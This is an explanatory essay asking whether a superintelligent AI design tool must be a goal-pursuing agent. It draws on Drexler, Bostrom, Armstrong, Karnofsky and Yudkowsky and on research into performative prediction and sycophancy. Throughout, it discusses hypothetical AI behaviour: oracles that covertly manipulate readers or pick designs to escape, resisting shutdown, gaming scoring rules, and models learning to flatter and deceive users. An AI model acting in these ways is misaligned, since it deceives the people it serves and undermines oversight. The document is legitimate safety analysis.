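# Must a superintelligent AI design tool be a goal-pursuing agent?

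## Design tools, oracles and agents: the question and its terms

An AI design tool is a computer system that proposes plans for something people want to build, such as a pump, a microchip or a piece of software. A superintelligent design tool would do this far better than any human team. Much of the writing on AI safety is about another kind of system, the agent, which pursues a goal by choosing actions for their expected effects on the world. The best-known accounts of catastrophic AI risk describe what a very capable agent would do, so it matters whether a superintelligent design tool would have to be one.

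On the surface, an AI design tool looks like a hazardous oracle. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler writes that a useful design system should be able to discuss what people want to build, explore candidate designs, assess how each would perform, and explain its proposals. To do this, it must model the outside world, form plans and communicate with people. Drexler identifies the same three abilities as what makes an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, hazardous. He draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes how an oracle might recruit the people who consult it as unwitting tools. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by leaving out one of these abilities, because the system would then be bad at design.

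An agent that can perform any task at a superhuman level can, by definition, design pumps, a conclusion that Drexler says "requires no further thought". Such an agent is therefore sufficient for the task, but whether it is necessary depends a good deal on what counts as an agent.

### Agents and utility functions

Traditional AI research defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. By that definition a thermostat is an agent, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out, and so is almost any design program that reads a request and prints a drawing. A definition this wide makes the question trivial. A narrower definition requires an agent to pursue a goal. One example is a program that runs a waterworks, switching on pumps and ordering spare parts to keep the reservoir full.

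The classical theory of rational choice gives the idea a mathematical form, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) summarises. The agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numbers called utilities. A utility function is the rule that gives every outcome its number, with a higher number for a more preferred outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how probable the action makes each of them:

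EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A utility maximiser is an agent that picks whatever action has the highest expected utility. Suppose the waterworks needs a new pump by June, and the utility function assigns 100 to an on-time pump and 40 to a late one. Supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.9, so choosing A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. Supplier B delivers on time with probability 0.6, so choosing B has an expected utility of only 76, and the maximiser orders from A.

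Real systems can only approximate this calculation, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* does not rule them out as agents for that reason. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) loosens the definition further, so that a system qualifies if it behaves enough like one that uses a model of the world to select and carry out plans for its objectives. The system need not contain an explicit objective function, and describing it as maximising something need not be helpful. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, and a system that can only answer questions could too, if it plans its answers in this way. Under this looser standard, restricting a design tool's output to text and drawings does not settle whether it is an agent.

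Agency may also come in degrees. *AI Agents That Matter* treats a system as more agentic when its environment is more complex, when it pursues complex goals without being told how, and when it needs less supervision. A design program might therefore become gradually more agentic as its makers improve it, without any single change that turns it into an agent.

### Oracles, tools and services

Several other terms describe systems by the job they do. The table imagines each of them at the waterworks.

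| Kind of system | Definition | When the waterworks needs a pump |
|---|---|---|
| AGI agent | A single agent able to do any intellectual task, usually imagined as a utility maximiser over states of the whole world | Designs the pump, orders the castings, hires the fitters and keeps acting until water flows |
| Oracle | An AI system that only answers questions | Replies that a bronze impeller would outlast a steel one |
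| Tool AI | An AI system that computes and displays options and leaves every action to its user | Displays forty impeller shapes with the cost and efficiency of each |
| AI service | A system that delivers a bounded result for a task, with bounded resources and in bounded time | Delivers a stress analysis of one casing after an hour of computing, then ends |

In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the record of a talk, Drexler observed that people who say "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) usually mean an AGI agent, so they assume an agent before anyone has argued for one. He prefers to speak of AI services. A design service is one that turns a request into a proposed design for something to be built.

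The categories overlap. *Thinking inside the box*, an article on how to control an oracle, defines one as a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits the system's outputs but not how it works internally. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Bostrom's example of a narrow superintelligent oracle is a pocket calculator, which does not make plans.

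"Tool" is similarly loose. *Superintelligence 16*, the same group's discussion of tool AI, quotes Bostrom's definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". This definition describes what the designers intended, and the finished system might behave otherwise. The terms "AI service" and "agent" also overlap. In Drexler's picture, some services are agents that people build as products for particular jobs. Unlike the AGI agent in the table, a service has limits on its task, resources and running time.

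### Instrumental convergence and the added goal

Safety researchers worry more about agents than about calculators largely because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same useful subgoals. The thesis goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions against modification and acquire resources, unless their builders explicitly counteract these tendencies. His chess robot, an example that *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses to a single line, has no aim except to play good chess. It can't play chess when switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. He argued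 that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources.

The thesis applies to systems that have final goals. A design system's three abilities, which are a world model, planning and communication, do not include a final goal or determine what the system uses them for. In the classic agent-risk pattern, a system with these abilities also has its own goals and pursues them through people or machines. In Drexler's description, the classic model gives the design task to an AGI agent that responds to a request by optimising a corresponding "utility function over states of the world".

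Suppose that the utility maximiser at the waterworks could also pressure a safety inspector to skip the final check, and that this would raise the probability of a pump running by June to 0.98. The expected utility would then be 98.8, higher than the 94 from ordering from supplier A and waiting. The utility function assigns values only to punctual and late pumps, so it includes no penalty for pressuring the inspector. A design service could use the same world model, with the same information about inspectors, to search instead for drawings that score well on simulated efficiency and cost. Pressuring an inspector would not raise any drawing's score.

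*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a reply to Omohundro on the blog of the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, relies on this difference. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves it searches, so more computing power could never lead it to strategies outside the game. That seems right for a program that searches chess positions or impeller shapes. But the argument doesn't rule out such strategies in a system that searches over actions in the world, which is the kind Omohundro had in mind when he described a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off.

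An agent with bounded goals might also avoid the convergent subgoals. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent whose goal soon expires has little reason to preserve itself after that. Drexler draws here on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If so, a very intelligent agent can have a small, bounded goal, and not every goal produces the convergent subgoals.

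But a modest goal does not by itself limit how much an agent does. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds a smaller gain than the one before, but the agent continues as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility. A pump designer with a goal of the same form could verify one pump forever. The definition of an AI service rules out this behaviour by limiting resources and time, whereas a limit on the result alone would not.

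### Three claims

The claim that a superintelligent design tool would be an agent may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The conceptual claim is that a sufficiently capable design tool must be an agent, however it is built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended something close to this in an old reply that *Superintelligence 15* reprints. He argues that good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a system must decide what to learn and how to think in order to find them, and that it needs goals to make those decisions. The argument establishes that a design tool must optimise something, but not that it must optimise a state of the world. A calculator also picks one right answer out of a vast number of wrong ones, without aiming at any state of the world. A single convincing example of a superhuman design tool that is not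 an agent would refute the conceptual claim.

The training claim is that machine learning will produce an agent even where nobody needs or wants one. A participant in the discussion at *Superintelligence 16* credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the worry that people might try to write a program that does not pursue a goal, and fail. Ordinary software seldom has this sort of bug, but engineers who train a neural network do not write its inner workings. They adjust its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve, and the result may surprise them. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, an update to the 2019 report, Drexler answers that large language models show that systems can learn a great deal "without striving and acting". This is good evidence about how a system can acquire knowledge, but weaker evidence about what the trained network does with it. *Is Power-Seeking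 AI an Existential Risk?* notes that a model trained to predict text might engage in something like planning as it writes, and that its outputs need not reveal this directly. Testing the training claim therefore requires experiments on trained systems, because a definition of "agent" cannot settle it.

The economic claim is that people will choose to build design tools as agents, as they already have with coding assistants, because human decisions are slow and expensive. This claim could be true even if the conceptual and training claims were both false.

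The claims also call for different responses. If the conceptual claim is true, the only way to avoid agents is to forgo superintelligent design tools. If the problem lies in training, it might have a technical fix. If it lies in incentives, it probably needs something more like the treaty against moving from tools to agents raised in the *Superintelligence 16* discussion.

### Four questions to ask of a system

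Labels such as "oracle" and "tool" leave too much open to decide between these claims. Four more specific questions do better.

1. What does the system optimise? It may be a score for drawings, the accuracy of an answer, or some condition of the world such as a full reservoir.
2. Does training reward effects in the world? A network that earns its reward from simulated efficiency has nothing to gain from persuading anybody. If the reward depends on how many customers buy the pump, training will favour whatever sells pumps, including misleading explanations.
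3. Who acts on the output? An engineer may study a drawing and reject it, or a factory may cast the part with no human review.
4. When does the process stop? The search may end after an hour or a thousand candidates, or it may continue for as long as there is anything left to improve.

None of the four is sufficient alone. The paperclip maker optimises something harmless and goes wrong on the stopping rule.

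Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) separate the conceptual claim from the economic one in *From AGI to ASI*. They hold that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, since high ability can in theory be separated from the pursuit of goals. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because of the practical pressure to reduce human oversight. They also argue that a question-answering language model is an agent with a narrow range of actions, all of them text, if it is in contact with a world that persists from one question to the next. In their view, even if its only goal is to keep its future prediction errors small, it has an implicit incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. At the waterworks, such an oracle might steer engineers back towards standard catalogue pumps, whose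 performance is easy to predict, even though the engineers would still make every decision. The incentive arises because the objective counts errors on future questions, which today's answers can influence.

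## The oracle that acts through the people who consult it

An oracle that steers engineers towards catalogue pumps does only modest harm. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a worse case, in which an oracle gets people to do for it what an agent would do for itself. Chapter 10 compares oracles with genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and with sovereigns, which pursue aims, possibly long-range ones, on their own. An oracle, which is a design tool when it supplies blueprints, seems less dangerous than a genie. As *Superintelligence 15* summarises the point, people who mean to lock a powerful system away might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions.

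### From an answer to an act

The argument has six steps.

1. The oracle has a goal, and events after its answer affect how far it attains that goal.
2. Its model of the world covers the people who will read the answer, so it can predict what they would do with each answer it might give.
3. Several answers would satisfy those people, who cannot tell which one serves the oracle's goal.
4. The oracle picks the answer with the best predicted consequences for its goal.
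5. The readers act on the answer. They build a machine, change a setting or hire somebody.
6. Their actions advance the oracle's goal, although none of them knows about it.

Suppose the waterworks asks for a pump controller. Two designs are equally cheap and efficient, but one needs a permanent internet connection, and the oracle predicts that it could copy itself out through that connection. It returns the connected design with a correct account of cost and efficiency, and the engineers install it. Everything the oracle told them was true, but it chose between two good designs for a reason they didn't know about.

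The first step gives the oracle a goal for what its answers bring about. Without that goal, it would have no reason to prefer the connected design. The other steps need only the three abilities that any good design tool has.

The formal model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle has a stake in how people act on its answers. The oracle maximises reward and can give any of a list of ordinary answers, or an answer *e* that eventually leads people to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle chooses *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this assumption deliberately pessimistic and adopt it because a safeguard that holds against the worst oracle should also hold against milder ones. This is a sensible way to test safeguards, but it isn't evidence that a question-answering system would have such a goal.

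If an oracle did try to manipulate its readers, it might succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which one person plays the oracle and tries to talk a supervisor into letting it out. The oracle's player won surprisingly often. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, likewise treats social engineering and growing dependence on the oracle as weaknesses that remain after engineers have secured the hardware, though it still rates oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, had similarly concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

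An oracle might manipulate people into promoting "its own hidden agenda" (Bostrom, quoted in a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, 2020). As a partial check, Bostrom suggests that its owners could build several slightly different oracles and compare their answers before acting. This assumes that the oracles do not coordinate. Drexler thinks designers can prevent coordination by giving the oracles different information and opposed objectives, rewarding critics for exposing bad answers, and keeping no memory between tasks. For the pump controller, a critic that looks for needless network connections would probably catch the trick.

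An oracle can contribute to harm even if it has no stake in the outcome. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an oracle that advises a defender and an attacker but cannot tell them apart. In one example, the two players hunt for a treasure that is in one of two places. A player who alone finds it gets 1, and if both find it, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player can expect 1/2. If the oracle tells only the defender where to look, the defender can expect 3/4, but if it tells both, each is back at 1/2. They also prove, for a broad class of two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, that public advice good enough to let the defender always find the best strategy also lets a modestly capable attacker find the best attack. An honest survey of a waterworks' weak points would likewise help both sides. This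 is a problem of misuse, and making the oracle less like an agent would not solve it.

### Scoring advice by its result if followed

Drexler grants that an oracle built to produce results would have reason to manipulate its clients. A plan produces nothing until somebody follows it, so a system that optimises its advice for results must also optimise it for acceptance. He replies that designers can instead score advice by the result it would have if the client followed it, without counting whether the client does.

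Suppose a consulting service offers waterworks a choice of maintenance plans. Plan A is worth 10 to a client who follows it, but half the clients refuse it because it looks disruptive. Plan B is worth 8, and 90% of clients accept it. A refusal is worth 0. The overall score of a plan is then

P(accept) × value if followed + P(refuse) × 0

which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for plan A and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for plan B. Now let the service exaggerate, by playing down the weeks of dry taps that plan A involves, and suppose that this raises acceptance of plan A to 90%.

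| Advice | Value if followed | Share of clients who accept | Overall score | Score if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described honestly | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Plan B, described honestly | 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 8 |
| Plan A, exaggerated | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 |

Under overall scoring, the exaggeration raises plan A's score from 5 to 9, and any acceptance rate above 72% would have put plan A ahead of plan B. A system that learns from overall scores therefore learns to persuade people to accept its plans. When the score counts only a plan's value if followed, plan A gets 10 whether or not the service describes it honestly, so a misleading description doesn't raise the score.

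The wording of the description neither raises nor lowers the score, so its accuracy has to come from something else, such as a separate check on what the service tells its clients.

Scoring by value if followed also has a drawback: it gives the top rank to a plan worth 11 that no client would accept. To fix this, Drexler would have the oracle offer a set of options, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks, and would judge the set by whether any option is worse than another on every count. The client, who knows how much disruption the town will tolerate, then chooses. This suits engineering, where customers already expect to weigh price against durability.

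A plan may also score 10 because one of its steps is to pressure the safety inspector. The new score removes only the reward for manipulating the client, and Bostrom warns that a powerful search may find solutions its designers never expected. Drexler accepts this. His scheme relies on the quality of the options and of their assessment to keep out plans that meet a request literally but harmfully.

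### When acceptance carries information

Drexler's reply relies on the claim that the expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how probable the action is. This can fail if clients who accept differ from those who refuse, because acceptance then reveals something about the client.

Suppose plan B's value of 8 is an average. Half the clients have old pipes and would get 12, and the other half have new pipes and would get 4. If everyone accepts, the average result among those who follow the advice is 8. The service then rewrites the advice to put off clients with new pipes, perhaps by adding alarming pictures of corrosion that they know does not concern them. Only clients with old pipes accept, and the average among followers is 12. The score has risen by half, although the plan is the same and each client with new pipes has lost a benefit of 4.

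Overall scoring would not have rewarded this trick, because the clients put off by the new wording lower the total to 0.5 × 12 = 6. So if we read Drexler's score as an average over the people who accept, it prevents one form of manipulation but allows another, in which a system raises its score by influencing who accepts.

Scoring the advice as though every client had been made to accept it fixes this. The flawed score is the expected value given that the client accepts, E(*V* | accept). The repaired score is E(*V* | do(accept)), where the operator "do", taken from work on causation, means that something outside the client's control sets acceptance to "yes". For the service, the repaired score is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 with either wording. The alarming pictures change who would have accepted, but the score no longer depends on that.

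Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a general condition under which a forecast conditional on an action does not affect its own accuracy. The condition holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. Pipe age violates the second part because it influences both whether a client accepts and how much the client gains. The first part can also fail, because a client who has read that a pump is superb may maintain it with unusual care, and the pump then does well partly because of the praise. Making every client accept does not remove that effect, so "followed" has to mean that the client carries out a fixed list of steps, including maintenance.

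Nobody can force real clients to accept advice, but an analyst can estimate the repaired score in other ways. One is to give more weight to the few clients with new pipes who accept. Suppose 90% of clients with old pipes accept, but only 10% of those with new pipes do. The plain average among followers is 11.2. Weighting each follower by one over their group's acceptance rate brings the estimate back to 8. This works only if the analyst has recorded pipe age, or whatever else distinguishes the groups, and it fails if nobody in one group accepts.

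Design tools can avoid this problem more easily. A simulator can run the same pump for every waterworks on a list, including those whose managers would have hated it. The simulated result does not depend on anyone's consent, so the service cannot raise its score by choosing who follows its advice, as long as the score comes from the simulator rather than the customer.

### Predictions that change what they predict

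People often want forecasts from an oracle, and a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues use the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many infections leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low, whereas a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, and infections rise. In this simplified case, no single forecast can come true. A conditional forecast, which predicts few infections with distancing and many without it, is correct whatever the government does.

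A forecast can also bring about its own truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money. If *p* is the announced probability, the actual probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

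Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are each exactly right once people have read them. The AI cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, although the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster its best score, on average, for reporting its real beliefs. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. At the bank the forecast does affect the event, so the guarantee fails. Announcing 10% is honest and gives an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing 100% raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054, the lowest of any announcement. An AI that minimised its penalty would therefore announce that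 a run was certain, which slightly overstates the probability and would probably cause one. It would do this without any interest in banks, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one with a 10% chance of happening.

The bank example is invented, but the problem is general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never honest. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring announcement as close to honesty as they like, if the forecast's influence is bounded. They show that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules for two-outcome questions that avoids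 this.

Conditional forecasts resolved the Covid-19 case, but they can give an oracle that maximises its score a reason to lie. Suppose that pump A will last ten years with probability 0.6 and pump B with probability 0.1, and that the waterworks buys whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle is honest, the waterworks buys pump A and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the oracle instead gives pump A a probability of 0.05, the waterworks buys pump B, whose failure is easy to predict, and the expected penalty is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie about pump A, because the waterworks never buys that pump. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this way even when their condition holds.

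One of their remedies adds the client's gain to the forecaster's score, so the forecaster loses when the client buys a bad pump. This works if the client takes the option with the best forecast. But it also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, and if the client hesitates, that stake brings back the incentive to exaggerate plan A.

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the stake instead. Their counterfactual oracle earns a score only for answers that nobody reads. Each time someone asks a question, a random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world, compares this with the hidden answer and pays the oracle accordingly. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people see what it wrote. The reward is

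*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer *o* with the true value *F*, and *I* is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it does not. An answer that talks its readers into something can gain nothing, because whenever there are readers there is no reward. The best the oracle can do is to report what it expects to happen in a world where nobody sees its report.

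They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors see a forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The only published forecast that would come true for this company is 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have an incentive to announce that number. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what companies earned when its forecasts were not published. Its error on published forecasts never went away, because it was still predicting what companies would earn if investors saw no forecast.

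That question is better for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings they can prove wrong by acting on them. It also proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the oracle's planning model. The oracle works out its answer for an imagined world in which no one reads it, but users still receive every answer.

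In the original design, people do lose some answers, and the rules for those cases are strict. Someone must find the correct answer to every question for which the oracle's answer is hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must try the treatment when the answer is hidden, or the oracle has no incentive to get it right. They must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then tailor its answer to a world in which people read the second's. The automatic judge must also be immune to manipulation.

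A counterfactual oracle could forecast how long a particular pump will last, if the waterworks will install the pump regardless of the answer. It is less suited to inventing pumps, because the value of a new design becomes clear only when someone builds it, and the oracle is scored only in cases where nobody has seen its design. An automated workshop could build the design without anyone seeing it, or a simulator could replace the workshop.

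Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. That would work for picking a pump from a catalogue, but an original design contains far more information than a short, safe answer could hold. Splitting the design among several oracles brings back the danger, because harmless pieces may be harmful when combined.

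### Advice that people like

Drexler's caveat to his proposal is that developers compete for users, and if success is measured by demand for a system's output, the most appealing advice will win, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. In such a market, a plan's score depends only on how often clients accept it. Plan A scores 0.5, plan B scores 0.9, and a worthless plan that flatters 95% of clients into accepting it beats both.

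OpenAI came close to running this experiment in April 2025, with the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update on 25 April made the model noticeably more eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

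Researchers had seen the mechanism before. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophantic answers in all five AI assistants they tested. In the human judgements that developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

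Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the fault hard to find by sampling conversations. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products, but it does show that a model can learn to manipulate people without being given that goal, simply because its reward depends on their reactions.

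This matters for design tools because they have to explain their proposals. A simulator can score a pump design, but the easiest way to score the accompanying text is to have engineers rate it. A tool trained on these scores could produce sound designs with explanations that oversell them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI systems and skilled human persuaders could change people's minds, using 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for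 a £1,000 prize. Most of the debaters returned for a second round after training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
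| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

The AI's lead seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This somewhat supports the low-bandwidth idea, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as the best humans in the study.

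Those participants were talking to a system whose only task was to change their minds. Bostrom's oracle would have to influence people while appearing to do something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment much closer to that situation. For eight weeks, a chatbot with hidden instructions argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment by the state to everyone. In a comparison of 2,566 people, the chatbot shifted attitudes in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely attitudes ordinarily vary). The effect is about as large as that of campaign advertisements, and its margin of error extends down to zero. It did not clearly grow over the eight weeks. When the chatbot argued its case directly, a single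 conversation shifted attitudes about ten times as much.

So slow, covert influence looks weaker than the oracle argument might suggest, at least for political opinions and with the chatbot that Velez and colleagues used. But an engineer who asks an oracle which controller to install has raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so the exchange is more like the single direct conversation. The engineer may also have no prior opinion to overcome. In the example of the two controllers, both designs met the specification and the engineers were ready to install either, so the oracle did not need to change anyone's mind.

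## Google Maps as a model for superintelligence: the 2012 dispute

Bostrom's oracle is dangerous because it has a goal that its answers can serve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that a very capable AI would not need a goal. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the research group where Yudkowsky worked. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a general AI would be an agent. He thought the default should be a tool, and the term "tool AI" comes from this critique.

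### Two instruction sets

Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as his model for superintelligence. The program scores several possible routes by distance, likely traffic and other factors, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it has no goal that tricking him would serve.

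He then reduces the tool and the agent to two short sets of instructions, which differ only in how they end.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | From the data D, work out which action A gives the highest value of P | The same |
| What follows | Show the user A, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

At the waterworks, P might be the number of days next year on which the reservoir is full, and A might be "replace the third pump in March". The tool prints this recommendation along with the next-best options, while the agent orders the pump.

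Karnofsky observed that nearly all existing software lets programmers separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose what the program does with the result. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. He suspected, though not with high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, programmers could make the same separation in a general AI. He allowed for exceptions, such as a "black box" copy of a human brain.

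Holden Karnofsky argued that his proposed tool would have no motive to deceive its users. It would calculate which action would maximise a parameter P and then display the result, without choosing what to display for its effect on P. It may misread a request and rank a bad option first, but only by mistake. He therefore distinguished his tool from the oracle in the literature, which he took to be an agent locked in a box.

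Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, give a fuller version of the program:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and remember the best action so far.
4. Report the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

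Only the prediction would need abilities beyond those of today's people and computers. Tallinn worried about the calculation itself, because a system facing a very hard question might take over more and more hardware to answer it. Karnofsky's program has no instruction to do that; it runs its loop on the machine it has and then prints its output.

Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily turn the program into an agent by adding a loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and performs that action. In his example, the loop queries it for which data to send over the internet in order to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky largely accepted this. He thought the tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy user, who might ask it for superweapons, but he attributed the danger to the user.

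By 2012 he also had answers to other objections. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend a measurement, as it would recommend anything else. If people use it to improve its own code, they can run the process for a set number of rounds and get another tool at the end. Anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would probably ignore safety theory anyway, so he thought security measures were a better way to stop such people.

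### What the report has to do

Yudkowsky (2012) replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepts that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but objects that "show the user a plan" is hard to turn into a program, even though it is easy to say in English.

Some plans are too complex for people to understand. The chess computer Deep Blue may recommend a pawn move, but the full justification for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold into the right shape. After a dozen such answers, users are trusting the program without being able to check its results.

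However, people can often check a design without following the reasoning behind it. A waterworks can run an odd-looking pump on a test bench for a month. A laboratory can make a protein and measure its shape, and a separate program such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, can make a first check. But each test checks only one thing, so a protein that folds correctly may still poison the patient. Some designs, such as a plan to reorganise a country's water supply, can't be tested on a bench at all.

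The program must also choose which effects to report, because every action has too many consequences to list. Yudkowsky imagines two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that she values the music may leave that out. Similarly, suppose a waterworks asks for the cheapest disinfectant that meets the legal limit on bacteria, and the best-scoring chemical also dissolves lead from old pipes. A report on cost and bacteria would be accurate but omit the lead. Engineering codes and checklists partly address this problem by requiring certain tests whether or not the client asks for them. But checklists are based on past failures, so they help least with new kinds of design.

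A program that tailors its report to the reader runs into a stranger problem. To explain something well, it has to predict what the reader will believe after each possible explanation. Yudkowsky suggests that the formal version of "describe the consequences to the user" would be something like "bring the user's beliefs closer to reality". Suppose the tool calculates that a new pump has an 80% chance of lasting ten years, and let *b*(*x*) be the probability that an engineer would assign to this after reading the text *x*. The program then looks for the text that minimises

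(*b*(*x*) − 0.8)²

The engineer distrusts software, so if the report gives the true figure of 80%, she believes 50%, for a penalty of 0.09. If it gives a false figure of 95%, she believes 80%, and the penalty is zero. A program designed to make her beliefs accurate would therefore print the false figure.

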